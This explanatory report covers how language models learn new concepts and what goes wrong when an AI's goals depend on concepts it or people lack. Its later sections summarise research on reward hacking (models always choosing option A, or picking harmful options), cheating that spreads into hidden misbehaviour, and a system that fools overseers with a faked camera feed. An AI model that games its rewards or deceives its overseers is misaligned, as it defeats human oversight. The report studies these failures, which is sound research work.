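The model could do well on this test just by matching topics, such as pairing one sentence about snow with another. Wang and colleagues therefore also used unrelated sentences and tested only whether the model could tell a new noun from a new verb, or an adjective from an adverb. It was right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

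They then had the model practise on thousands of words, replacing each one with the same placeholder token. They trained only the embeddings of this token and of a second token that separated the sentences. Accuracy rose to 87% on the first test and 83% on the second. The placeholder stood for a different word each time, so its embedding couldn't store any one meaning. It probably prompts the model to work out the meaning from the surrounding sentences, which the frozen layers could already do to some extent.

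Examples often leave part of a word's meaning open. In one sentence, a collector inspected an antique watch, sighed and called it a "swiz". The model defined the word as "a thing that is not genuine or authentic", which leaves out deliberate trickery. But nothing in the sentence shows that anyone meant to deceive the collector, so a person might well have given the same definition.

### New roles for familiar words

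A prompt can also give a familiar word a new role. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" on a grid. They showed Llama 3.1-8B only a long list of words, produced by moving at random between neighbouring squares. As the list grew, the model's representations of the words shifted to match the layout of the grid.

Park and colleagues measured this with the *Dirichlet energy*, which adds up the squared distances between the representations of neighbouring words:

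*E* = sum of ‖**h**ᵢ − **h**ⱼ‖² over all neighbouring pairs *i*, *j*.

Suppose the hidden order is apple, bird, sand, and each representation is a single number. If the numbers start at 0, 3 and 1, the energy is 9 + 4 = 13. If they change to 0, 1 and 2, it falls to 1 + 1 = 2. The energy would also fall if all the numbers shrank, so it helps to divide it by the sum of squared differences over all pairs. The ratio falls from 13/14 = 0.93 to 2/6 = 0.33.

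Strong existing associations persisted alongside new ones. The model learned to follow a scrambled order of the days of the week, but the usual order remained the main pattern in its activity, and the new order appeared as a weaker pattern beside it.

However, a model may be unable to use such a representation for anything else. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) followed the list of words with examples of a rule, such as "give the word two squares further down", and asked the model to apply the rule to a new word. Open models from the Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families were right only about 40% of the time on a grid of 16 words, even though their internal activity reflected the grid. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some of these models scored over 75%.

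The much stronger GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 did better when the words formed a line but failed on grids. The Gemini models got nearly everything right once they had the coordinates, so they could learn the rule and apply it. Here the models learned more from a short description than from a list of 1,500 words.

These results complicate Yetman's test for a concept, which requires an internal state to help cause behaviour. The grid representation seems to pass when the model has to continue the list, since Park and colleagues found that changing the representation affected the model's predictions. It mostly fails when the model has to apply a rule.

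### Explaining a word and working with it

A model can also explain a new word correctly and then fail at a task that involves it. *CNEO-BENCH* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 4,759 new Chinese expressions. Many are puns, such as "886", which sounds like "bye-bye" in Mandarin. The best model, Kimi-K2.5, correctly defined 68% of the expressions, and GPT-5.1 correctly defined 51%.

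For some puns, the models also had to produce the original phrase. Even when they had defined a sound-alike pun correctly, they failed at this between 24% (DeepSeek-V3.2) and 54% (Gemma 3 27B) of the time. Most of these failures were paraphrases of the original. For example, *shí lè zhì* is a string of unrelated characters that sounds like *shī le zhì*, "to have lost one's wits". Kimi-K2.5 explained the pun but gave the original as *shī zhì*, "dementia".

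They show that the models lack some knowledge of the word's form, but not necessarily of the concept. Many people use "OK" correctly without knowing what the letters originally stood for.

When the task was about meaning, the models did better at using the words than at defining them. "Fish farming", for example, is now slang for keeping several romantic prospects going at once. GPT-5.1 correctly defined 55% of old words with new meanings, but 96% of the time it could pick out which of four sentences used the new meaning. The 96% may overstate what it understood, because the other three sentences all used the ordinary meaning, so a model could choose the odd one out without knowing what the slang meant.

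Zhao and colleagues also tried teaching the models 1,058 expressions that GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5 had all failed to define, by giving them example sentences. With one sentence per expression, the models defined 37% to 50% of the expressions correctly, and with three they defined 53% to 67%. Another model had written the sentences after being given the definitions, so they may reveal more about the meaning than a typical social media post would.

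### Training one new word

A *neologism* is a newly made word. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, John Hewitt and three colleagues at Google DeepMind taught new words to Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. To teach it a word for flattering answers, for example, they did the following:

1. Freeze all of the model's weights, including its existing embeddings.
2. Add a new word, here written "~flattery", to the vocabulary. Its embedding starts as a copy of the one for an unrelated word, such as "single". The model can read the new word but can't write it.
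3. Take 700 ordinary questions and add "Give me a ~flattery answer" to each. Have a stronger model write flattering answers, three per question, and pair each with an ordinary answer.
4. Adjust the new embedding, and nothing else, until the model prefers the flattering answers.

The last step needs a *loss*, a number that gets smaller as the model gets closer to the desired behaviour. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, repeated the method on another model, Mistral 7B, and spell out the formula. Let *r*(*y*) be the change in the logarithm of an answer's probability compared with the original model. If *y*⁺ is the flattering answer and *y*⁻ the ordinary one, then

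loss = −ln σ(β[*r*(*y*⁺) − *r*(*y*⁻)]) − ln σ(β*r*(*y*⁺)),

where σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*z*)) and β is 0.2. If neither probability has changed, both values of *r* are 0 and the loss is 0.69 + 0.69 = 1.39. If *r*(*y*⁺) rises to 10 and *r*(*y*⁻) falls to −10, the loss is 0.02 + 0.13 = 0.15. A rise of 10 makes the whole answer about 22,000 times as probable, but in an answer of 100 tokens this takes an increase of only about 10% per token. The second part of the loss stops the training from succeeding merely by making ordinary answers less likely.

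Hewitt's team measured success as the share of the gap that the new word closed between Gemma's normal behaviour and the training answers:

gap closed = (new score − normal score) ÷ (training score − normal score).

Gemma's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers for the one-sentence word averaged 1.2. With the new word, Gemma's answers averaged about two sentences, which closed 98% of the gap. The team also tried replacing the word with a description based on the model's answers about it, and teaching the word with ten examples in the prompt.

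| Behaviour | New word | Description | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | not tested |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | not tested |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 71% |
| Using "like" a lot | 103% | 32% | 13% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 30% |
| Refusing to answer | 95% | 76% | 67% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 49% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 46% |

A figure above 100% means the behaviour was stronger than in the training answers. The averages understate the new word's advantage over examples, because the 46% covers only five behaviours, and on those five the new word closed about 100% of the gap. But the comparison is between ten examples and 2,100, and a small model may be bad at learning from a prompt. With the same kind of prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 96% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 86%.

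An ordinary instruction may work as well as a newly trained word. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry trained a new word to mean answers of under 50 words. Using the word closed 95.5% of the gap, while giving Mistral the instruction they had used to create the training answers closed 94.8%. For answers suited to young children, the new word closed 69% and the instruction 86%. The method is therefore most promising for concepts that people can't easily describe.

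Hewitt's team tried one concept of this kind, which they called "likely". An answer counted as likely if a Gemini model gave it a clearly higher probability than it gave a reference answer. Gemma succeeded 28% of the time with five examples in the prompt, and 67% of the time with a new word trained for the concept. Brevity may explain some of this success, since 63% of the answers produced with the new word were also short. The team replies that when it asked for likely answers with many numbers, only 4% were short, so the word didn't simply mean "short". But only 24% of those answers were likely, so brevity may still explain a good part of the result.

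### Asking the model what the word means

Since the rest of the model is unchanged, researchers can ask it in English what a new word means. Gemma had never been given a description of the word for wrong answers, but its reply described such responses as showing "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". To produce the table's description column, the team asked Gemma twelve questions about each word and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to turn the replies into an instruction.

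A description can score high without being accurate. The description for wrong answers was an instruction to reply with random words or strings of characters and to make spelling mistakes. It closed 127% of the gap because gibberish is not a correct answer. But the training answers were supposed to be factually wrong or flawed, and few people would describe those as gibberish.

Single-word descriptions did much worse. When the team asked for synonyms, the most common one closed 25% of the gap on average and the best one 39%. Some of the synonyms seem to come from the embedding that the new word started with. The word for short answers started as a copy of "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. The word for using "like" a lot started as a copy of "single", and its synonyms included "solitary" and "lone". A model's description of a new word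 may therefore partly reflect the word's starting embedding.

The synonym "lack", mentioned earlier, came from an early experiment with a word for one-sentence answers. Gemma's output described that word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". Adding "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions cut the average length of Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its recipe for tiramisu became "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." "Lack" also cut the median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no part in the training, from 37 sentences to 4.

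Hewitt's team calls "lack" a *machine-only synonym*, a word that has the same effect on models as the new word but seems unrelated to it when people read it. The result from Gemini shows that the association isn't a quirk of one model, though Google made both models. It's less clear that people don't share the association, because the team didn't test people. Someone asked for "a lack answer" might also guess that it should leave things out.

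### Fodor's argument

Gemma could presumably flatter people before it had a special word for flattery, since a description in ordinary English worked about as well. If so, the lesson gave the model a new name for something it could already do. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that this is true of all concept learning. The University of Warwick lecture notes *Carey and Quinian bootstrapping* (2016) sum up the crucial step in his argument as "You cannot learn what you cannot represent".

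Suppose a child has to learn from examples that "blick" means "red or square". According to Fodor, the only way to learn a concept is to form a hypothesis about it and test it, so the child has to test something like "a thing is a blick if and only if it is red or square". To form that hypothesis, the child must already have the concept "red or square", and so can learn only that "blick" is the word for it.

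The blog post *fodor on concepts* (2013) puts the point in terms of a *hypothesis space*, the set of all hypotheses a learner can consider. A theory of learning explains how evidence leads the learner from one hypothesis to another, but it assumes the space is already given.

With "blick", a natural reply is that the child had the parts and learned to combine them. Fodor at first allowed for this kind of learning but later rejected it too. The argument is harder to answer for *primitive* concepts, which have no parts to combine. But the argument doesn't imply that everyone is born with every concept. Deigan (2021) explains in *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo* that Fodor accepted that people might acquire concepts through processes that don't count as learning.

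Deigan thinks even hypothesis testing can produce new concepts. In the version published in 2023, Deigan argues that Fodor confuses doing something with having the ability to do it. A beginner at darts may hit the bullseye once by luck. Similarly, a mind that generates hypotheses partly at random may form one it couldn't have formed at will, and then find that it fits the evidence.

### Carey's reply

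The psychologist Susan Carey accepts that children start with rich concepts but denies that they can build all later concepts by combining those. *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (Carey, 2014) answers Fodor's challenge by appealing to *bootstrapping*, a process that creates new primitives. The main example is how children learn to count.

1. A child memorises "one, two, three, four, five" as a list, much like a nursery rhyme. The words are *placeholders*, which have an order but no meaning as numbers.
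2. Over many months, the child learns what "one", "two" and "three" mean by connecting them with small groups of objects.
3. The child notices that moving to the next word in the list goes with adding one object.
4. The child applies this to the whole list, so that "seven" comes to mean one more than six.

On this account, the child couldn't think about exactly seven things at the start, so "seven" was not a hypothesis the child could test. The memorised list provided a structure that the child's earlier concepts lacked. Carey (2011), in *Precis of the origin of concepts*, also distinguishes between the concepts that learning starts with and the primitives that adults use to define other concepts. If these are different, an adult primitive doesn't have to be innate.

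Cognition and Culture's *Could preschoolers learn to reason deductively?* raises two difficulties: what counts as a new concept, and how the placeholders get their meaning. To notice that the next word goes with one more object, the child must already be able to think "one more". Someone who agrees with Fodor can say that "seven" is just "one more" applied several times. Carey can answer that the child couldn't have applied it that way without the list of number words. Under this report's definition of a conceptual gap, they disagree about whether the young child can build the concept of seven or needs something from outside first.

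Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Beyond the building blocks model*, agree with Carey that people can learn new primitives, but think processes other than bootstrapping can produce them too.

### What a frozen model can show

Fodor's argument applies better to in-context learning than to training. A model that reads sentences about "dax" has fixed weights and has to settle on a meaning those weights can represent. Training changes the weights a little at a time to reduce an error, which doesn't require the model to form a hypothesis about the concept. Fodor might well not count this kind of change as learning, but it could still give a network a concept it couldn't represent before.

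Neologism learning falls between the two. If *F* stands for the frozen layers and **e** for the new embedding, then

output = *F*(prompt, **e**).

Training changes **e** but not *F*. If the model flatters people when its input contains the new word, the frozen layers must already have been able to produce flattery from some input. This is good evidence that the model already had the necessary procedures.

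Teaching a model a concept through a trained embedding doesn't show that the model already had the concept, because the embedding can also bring in information. Each of Mistral's embeddings has 4,096 numbers, which can hold 65,536 bits at 16 bits per number. An instruction of 20 tokens from Mistral's vocabulary of 32,000 can hold at most about 300 bits. It is unknown how much of the embedding's capacity the training uses. In principle, a trained embedding could add a new ability without changing the rest of the model, as a new program can on an old computer.

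To show that a model had gained a concept, researchers would need a new word whose effect no description in ordinary language can match. "Likely" is the best candidate so far, but Hewitt's team compared it only with examples, not with a careful description. Even if every description they tried had failed, another might still work.

The new word would also have to work in sentences unlike those in its training, and Gemma's words did so only partly. After training on a single sentence pattern, they closed about 100% of the gap in that pattern but scored 52% when a prompt combined two of the words, such as those for one-sentence answers and flattery. Training on more varied sentences raised this to 76%. In Mistral, adding the word for short answers cut the effect of the word for child-friendly answers from 69% to 23%. A person who understands "short" and "simple" can give an answer that is both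 without practicing the combination.

Carey's account suggests a different experiment. Number words get their meaning partly from one another, so researchers could train a group of new words whose meanings depend on each other in the same way. If the frozen model could then solve problems it couldn't solve with any prompt in ordinary words, that would be much better evidence of a new concept than a change in the length or tone of its answers.

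## What goes wrong when a goal refers to a concept the system does not have?

A chatbot that lacks a concept usually gives a bad answer, but a system pursuing a goal that depends on a missing concept may work competently towards something nobody asked for. Alignment researchers first explored this problem with thought experiments about physics, and later with small trained agents and language models.

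### A machine that makes diamonds

The LessWrong tutorial *ontology identification* describes a system whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond seems easy to define as carbon atoms that are each bonded to four other carbon atoms, so any trouble with this goal can't come from the vagueness of human values.

One difficulty is finding "carbon" inside the system. The programmers could show it diamonds and graphite and see which parts of its internal activity respond, but the system might later reorganise that activity, and they would have to start again. The other difficulty is that the system's model of physics may change.

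Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. They build a system with unlimited computing power that can consider only worlds made of indivisible atoms. Its goal is to maximise the number of carbon atoms bonded to four others. Then experiments reveal nuclear and quantum effects. A person would conclude that a carbon atom has a nucleus with six protons and carry on making diamonds, but this system can't represent a nucleus. According to the tutorial, the simplest atomic world that fits the new evidence is probably one with a giant computer, built from indivisible atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the system's camera. The system would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the imaginary world around that computer, and it's not obvious what it would do in the real world.

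Letting the system consider other kinds of physics doesn't help if the goal stays the same. A formula that looks for indivisible carbon atoms finds none in a quantum world, so it gives every outcome there a score of 0. If the system is 99.9999% sure that the world is quantum, the expected score of an action *a* is

0.999999 × 0 + 0.000001 × *D*(*a*),

where *D*(*a*) is the number of diamonds the action would produce in a world of indivisible atoms. The first term is the same for every action, so the second one decides everything. The system acts as though it were certain of a theory that it almost completely rejects.

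The obvious fix is to redefine carbon as any atom with six protons, but that raises new questions. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but is heavier, because it has eight neutrons instead of the usual six. Whether a carbon-14 diamond counts depends on what the person who wanted diamonds cares about. The tutorial compares this to discovering chimpanzees. People who have met only humans and rocks can easily sort everything into persons and non-persons. A chimpanzee has some of the abilities that make people value one another and lacks others, and a complete description of its brain wouldn't settle how much anyone should care about it.

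The system could ask its programmers what they meant. But it also has to know what a programmer is, and if its definition mentions atoms, the same discovery breaks that definition too.

A practical system would probably model the world at several levels of description rather than atom by atom. It could keep "diamond" as the name of a hard, sparkly material while revising its theory of what the material is made of. The tutorial describes this approach as promising but notes that there was no formal theory of such models. It also predicts that real systems will run into the problem long before they discover new physics, because they may find more efficient ways to represent things they already know about.

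### Carrying a goal into a new model

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed a general method for updating a goal. An *ontological crisis* occurs when a system replaces its model of the world and its goal no longer has a clear meaning in the new one. De Blanc represents the goal as a *utility function*, which gives each state of the old model a number. The method builds a map from the new states to the old ones and gives each new state the value of the old state it maps to. If a new state *s* maps partly to several old states *o*, its value is the weighted average

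*U*new(*s*) = sum of φ(*o* | *s*) × *U*old(*o*),

where φ(*o* | *s*) is the share of *s* that maps to *o*.

To choose the shares, de Blanc adds a second map in the opposite direction. A program then adjusts both maps until each model, translated into the other, predicts nearly the same action effects and sensor readings as the other.

De Blanc tried this on a system in a corridor. The old model had four places and the new one had five. The goal was to stand at the right-hand end. The program matched the ends correctly and split the new middle place almost equally between the two old middle places (0.503 and 0.496). The split did no harm because both old places had a value of 0.

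It can do harm when the old states have different values. Suppose a hospital system's old model has two states, "alive" (worth 1) and "dead" (worth 0), and its new model has four:

| New state | Share "alive" | Share "dead" | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Asleep | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brain-dead on a ventilator | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Heart and brain stopped | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The value of the third state is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The system would therefore prefer certain brain death to a treatment with a 40% chance of full recovery and a 60% chance of death, even though nobody chose that preference.

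The 0.5 comes from the sensors. Suppose a monitor shows signs of life 90% of the time when a patient is "alive", 10% of the time when the patient is "dead", and 50% of the time when the patient is brain-dead. If *w* is the share that maps to "alive", the predictions match when

0.9*w* + 0.1(1 − *w*) = 0.5,

so *w* = 0.5. Now suppose the hospital buys a monitor that shows signs of life in brain-dead patients 70% of the time, with the other figures unchanged. Then *w* rises to 0.75, and so does the value of keeping someone in that state. The full method also compares how the states change over time, but that is still a matter of prediction and not of what anyone wants.

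A person might also arrive at 0.5, for example because they are unsure whether a brain-dead patient counts as alive. The match would be a coincidence, because the person's number would reflect moral uncertainty, while the map's number measures how similar the sensor readings are.

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. In the corridor test, the program reached different solutions from different starting points, and de Blanc reported the best of ten. When a split affects the goal, the starting point could affect what the system values.

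### Ghosts and strangers

De Blanc assumes the designers understand the system's first model well enough to write a goal in its terms. But people's values refer to things in their own models of the world, which an AI system may not share. The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls this the *pointers problem*.

*The Pointers Problem* starts from the *latent variable*, an unobserved quantity that a model of the world uses to explain what is observed. Eyes detect light, and the brain infers trees, cars and other people's moods from it. People mostly value these inferred things, and want them to actually be good, not just look good. For example, someone can hope that a missing friend is happy even if they will never find out.

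An AI system could try to maximise a person's own estimate of the value of the latent variables in their model of the world. Wentworth imagines a system that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person gives worlds with mass graves a low rank, but doesn't notice killings that the pictures leave out. The system may then learn to prefer worlds in which killings stay out of the news.

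Having people rank the system's possible actions wouldn't solve this, because they often can't predict what the actions will lead to. An action may not even fit into their model of the world. Genetic engineering, for example, might not have fitted into a premodern person's model of the world.

Alternatively, the system could try to maximise *u*(*X*) itself, but its own model may contain nothing that corresponds to *X*. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy. The person's model includes ghosts but predicts the world badly, and a more accurate one would have no ghosts to make happy.

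Unlike "ghost", "tree" names a pattern that Wentworth expects even an alien could recognise, because knowing about one tree helps to predict others. (Whether different learners do arrive at the same concepts is a separate question.) The hardest cases may be concepts in between, such as "alive", which corresponds to something real in nearly every case but fails to in a few.

A system cannot learn all of a person's values just by watching what they do. Each person's actions affect only a small fraction of the people alive, so they reveal little about how much that person values the happiness of the rest. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx calls this the *value generalization problem*, because a system has to predict most of a person's values from a small sample.

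### When one concept becomes two

In episode 18 of AXRP (2022), a podcast about AI safety, Stuart Armstrong calls this kind of problem *model splintering*, in which the features that defined a goal break down as the model of the world changes. For example, people once had a single idea of how hot something was, which has since split into a physical quantity defined by energy and entropy, and the sensation of feeling hot.

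Armstrong places such cases on the same scale as ordinary ones, such as whether a car in a new colour is still a car. He calls extending a concept across such changes *concept extrapolation*. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues argue in *Concept Extrapolation* (2023) that alignment requires it.

Suppose a system learns from pictures in which every smiling person has the word "happy" printed below and every unsmiling person has "sad". The face and the word always agree, so the system has no reason to separate them. Then it becomes able to edit the text and can put "happy" under an unsmiling face. Armstrong proposes that the system should detect that the two features no longer always agree and produce a candidate goal for each.

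Hundreds of features could fit the same labels. In another of Armstrong's examples, a picture of one 0 above another is labeled "zero", and a picture of one 1 above another is labeled "one". A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each curve of each digit would also predict the label. New pictures can narrow down the candidates even without labels. If many of them show a 0 above a 1, it becomes useful to ask whether the label refers to the top digit or the bottom one.

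Once it has several readings, the system can ask a person to choose. If nobody is available, it can keep all of them and look for a plan that does reasonably well on each. The result depends on how it combines them:

| Plan | Score on reading 1 | Score on reading 2 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

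A system that maximises the average score picks plan B, while a more cautious one that maximises the lowest score picks plan C. Averaging also requires all readings to be scored on a common scale. If the scores for reading 2 ran from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, the averages for B and C would be 0.85 and 0.90, and the first system would pick C as well. The cautious rule fails when there are so many readings that every plan scores 0 on at least one of them, because all plans then tie.

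All these remedies require the system to detect that its goal could mean more than one thing. That is often the hard part, as with the plankton classifier that treats two copepod species as one.

### Coins, gems and cheese

In experiments, AI systems have learned a nearby concept instead of the intended one. Most of these experiments use *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges monsters to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agents still dodged the monsters but usually went past the coin to the end of the level.

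Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal. This can be more dangerous than incompetence because a skilled system can do more damage.

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over only the last fifth of a level learned to find coins anywhere in a level.

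A system can learn a substitute for the intended goal even when the two don't match perfectly in training. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, agents got a reward for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. Chests outnumbered keys in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When keys outnumbered chests, the agents often still collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though the extra keys were useless.

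It's hard to predict which concept a learner will pick up. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour mattered more than shape. In a larger experiment, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more than colour. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black diamond, some of them on two objects in turn, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects.

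The agents' choices were consistent, however. Brown and Young used some of each agent's choices to score the objects, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, even for features the second goal didn't have. This suggests that researchers may be able to predict an agent's substitute goal from its whole training history, but not from the last task alone.

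These experiments don't show that the agents lacked the relevant concepts. The CoinRun agent may have represented the coin without using it to choose its moves. Langosco and colleagues found that the part of the agent that chose moves and the part that predicted rewards had learned different substitutes for the coin, so the agent may not have had a single goal.

### Testing the remedies

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tested concept extrapolation on the same game. The program compared the training levels with pictures from 50 new levels, with no reward information for the new levels, and produced two candidate goals, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. One version of the agent maximised the average of the two. For the other version, a person looked at one picture for each goal and chose the correct goal.

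| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| Average of both goals | 65.42% |
| A person chose the goal | 71.70% |

Ordinary training beat random movement by only 3.6 percentage points, probably because the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters. Asking a single question raised the advantage to 16.2 points. The agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, so the paper's claim to have solved this problem is too strong. The method is also the company's proprietary algorithm, and the question was easy because anyone can tell a coin from a wall. Someone choosing between two definitions of being alive may not know the answer.

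Another approach is to change the training so that the goals lead to different behavior. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why ordinary training may not correct a rare mistake. Suppose a simulated mouse searches for cheese, which is in the corner in 999 of every 1,000 mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner scores 1 in those mazes and 0 in the other, so it averages 0.999 out of a possible 1. If training stops once the average is within 0.01 of the best possible, it can easily end with a mouse that always goes to the corner.

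Their alternative uses *regret*, the difference between the best possible score in a maze and the score the system gets. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 0 in most mazes and 1 in the unusual one. A second program looks for mazes with high regret and trains the mouse on those. The unusual maze therefore becomes common in training until the mouse learns to go to the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a system which nearly minimises its worst-case regret will do nearly as well as possible in any mixture of the mazes available in training. Existing training programs only approximately minimise worst-case regret, and they were more reliable than ordinary training but still failed in some cases.

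The proof assumes that the designers can create the revealing situations and give the correct reward in them. They can do this for cheese, but not for a situation that nobody can simulate, or one in which people don't yet know what they want. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), which is mainly about getting a system to reveal what it knows, includes a general proof that training may lead to goal misgeneralisation when the training environment fits more than one goal.

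Changing the explanation that accompanies training can change what a language model learns. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) summarises research on models that learned to cheat for rewards and then misbehaved seriously in other ways. When the prompts presented the cheating as acceptable, the models still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour disappeared. One interpretation is that the models learned something like "behave badly" without the explanation and "do what is allowed here" with it. But the same paper cites a 2026 finding that such prompts can leave the misbehaviour hidden until something in the context triggers it.

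### Do language models already have the right concepts?

Unlike the CoinRun agents, which were trained only on their game, a modern language model is trained on an enormous amount of text about what people value. It can explain that a person who asks for happy people doesn't mean pictures of them. Some researchers therefore think AI systems already represent human values well enough, and that the hard part is getting them to act on those values.

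Armstrong gives a reason to expect that a system could find the right concepts. If it learns a goal from videos of happy people, "videos of happy people" fits the training data best. But a system with a good model of the world would also find "people who are actually happy" much more easily than a goal about share prices or the moons of Jupiter. The designers would then mainly have to rule out the goal about videos. Armstrong says he strongly believes this but hasn't proved it.

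Experiments also show that a model can work out the right answer and not act on it. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, trained small language models on 1,266 multiple-choice mathematics problems in which the correct answer was always option A. Only correct answers were rewarded, but a model could get them by solving the problems or by always choosing A. The researchers tested the models on 135 problems with the answers shuffled. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, and its share of A answers rose from 26% to 94%.

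Many of the models could still do the mathematics. In about 66% of the test problems, Qwen2.5-3B's written reasoning supported the right answer but the model chose the wrong option, according to another model that checked the reasoning. After training with shuffled answers, this happened in only 6% of the problems. A stricter check, which looked for the correct number at the end of the reasoning, lowered the 66% figure to 19%. The largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, did this much less often, at 5% on the first check and 2% on the stricter one.

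The habit of choosing A spread to questions about values. Given a choice between a harmful option and honest work, the trained Qwen2.5-1.5B chose the harmful option 84% of the time when it was A and never when it was B. The base model almost never chose the harmful option in either position, though this test used only one question. Mishra and colleagues then trained the models further with shuffled answers. In two of the Qwen2.5-1.5B runs, the model still chose A for about 84% of a small set of questions on other subjects.

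These results support the view that having a concept and acting on it are separate problems. They don't show that the concepts are good enough, because school mathematics has clear answers and the models had seen many similar problems. The objection is that a concept may work in ordinary situations but fail in ones unlike the training data, and a powerful system could put people in such situations.

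Rare errors matter more when a system searches for the best plan. Suppose a system uses a learned concept to judge a million plans and gets 99.9% of them right, which leaves 1,000 errors. If 100 plans are excellent and every error is a bad plan that the system rates as excellent, then it rates 1,100 plans as excellent and about 91% of them are bad. If only a tenth of the errors are of this kind, half of the plans it rates as excellent are still bad. Yet the concept could seem almost perfect when people test it on typical plans.

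More examples of human judgments would reduce such errors where people agree, but they can't supply answers that people don't have, as with some questions about brain death or chimpanzees. Armstrong doubts that human values have a hidden true form for a system to discover, so he regards how well AI systems can extend those values as an experimental question.

People have sometimes extended their own values well. Armstrong's example is the 1776 statement that "all men are created equal", which later generations extended to support votes for women. An AI system with an accurate model of American values in 1776 might not have made that extension, and most of the signers would probably have rejected it if the system had asked them.

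## What goes wrong when the system has concepts that people lack?

A system that is unsure what people want can ask them, but people can judge a plan only in terms of concepts they have. If a plan depends on a concept that only the system has, people may approve it without knowing what it will do. To judge it properly, they would need the system to explain the plan in terms they understand, and a way to check that the explanation is accurate.

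### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that runs a vault's machinery to protect a diamond. One part of it, the predictor, takes a possible series of actions and predicts what the vault's camera would show. People watch the predicted video, and the system carries out actions whose video looks good to them.

Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or put a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond in its usual place. The video would look perfect, but the predictor could hardly have predicted it without representing the screen somewhere in its internal activity. Getting the system to reveal such information is the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*.

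The obvious approach is to add a *reporter*, a second part that reads the predictor's activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Developers would train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly in complicated ones. Two different kinds of reporter would pass this training. A *direct translator* finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

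| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe | "Yes" | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Diamond stolen in plain view | "No" | "No" | "No" |
| Diamond stolen, clumsy screen | "No" | "No" | "No" |
| Diamond stolen, perfect screen | "No" | "Yes" | None they can trust |

Training can use only the first three rows, where the reporters give the same correct answers. If people get some labels wrong, the comparison favours the wrong reporter. With 1% of the labels wrong, the direct translator would match 99% of them, while the human simulator would match all of them because it copies the mistakes.

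Christiano and colleagues consider several remedies and look for a plausible case in which each one fails. One remedy is to have a person secretly tamper with the camera and then label the video, so that the labels reflect tampering an ordinary viewer would miss. A reporter could still match those labels by simulating a more careful viewer who checks for every trick a person might think of, but it would then miss a trick based on physics that no person knows.

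AI assistants could teach people the physics they lack. But training a network to predict something may take far less computation than producing an explanation that people can follow, so the predictor could still use physics that people don't understand. People could instead try to adopt the predictor's model of the world, but the most accurate model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", and then people couldn't use it to answer the question they care about.

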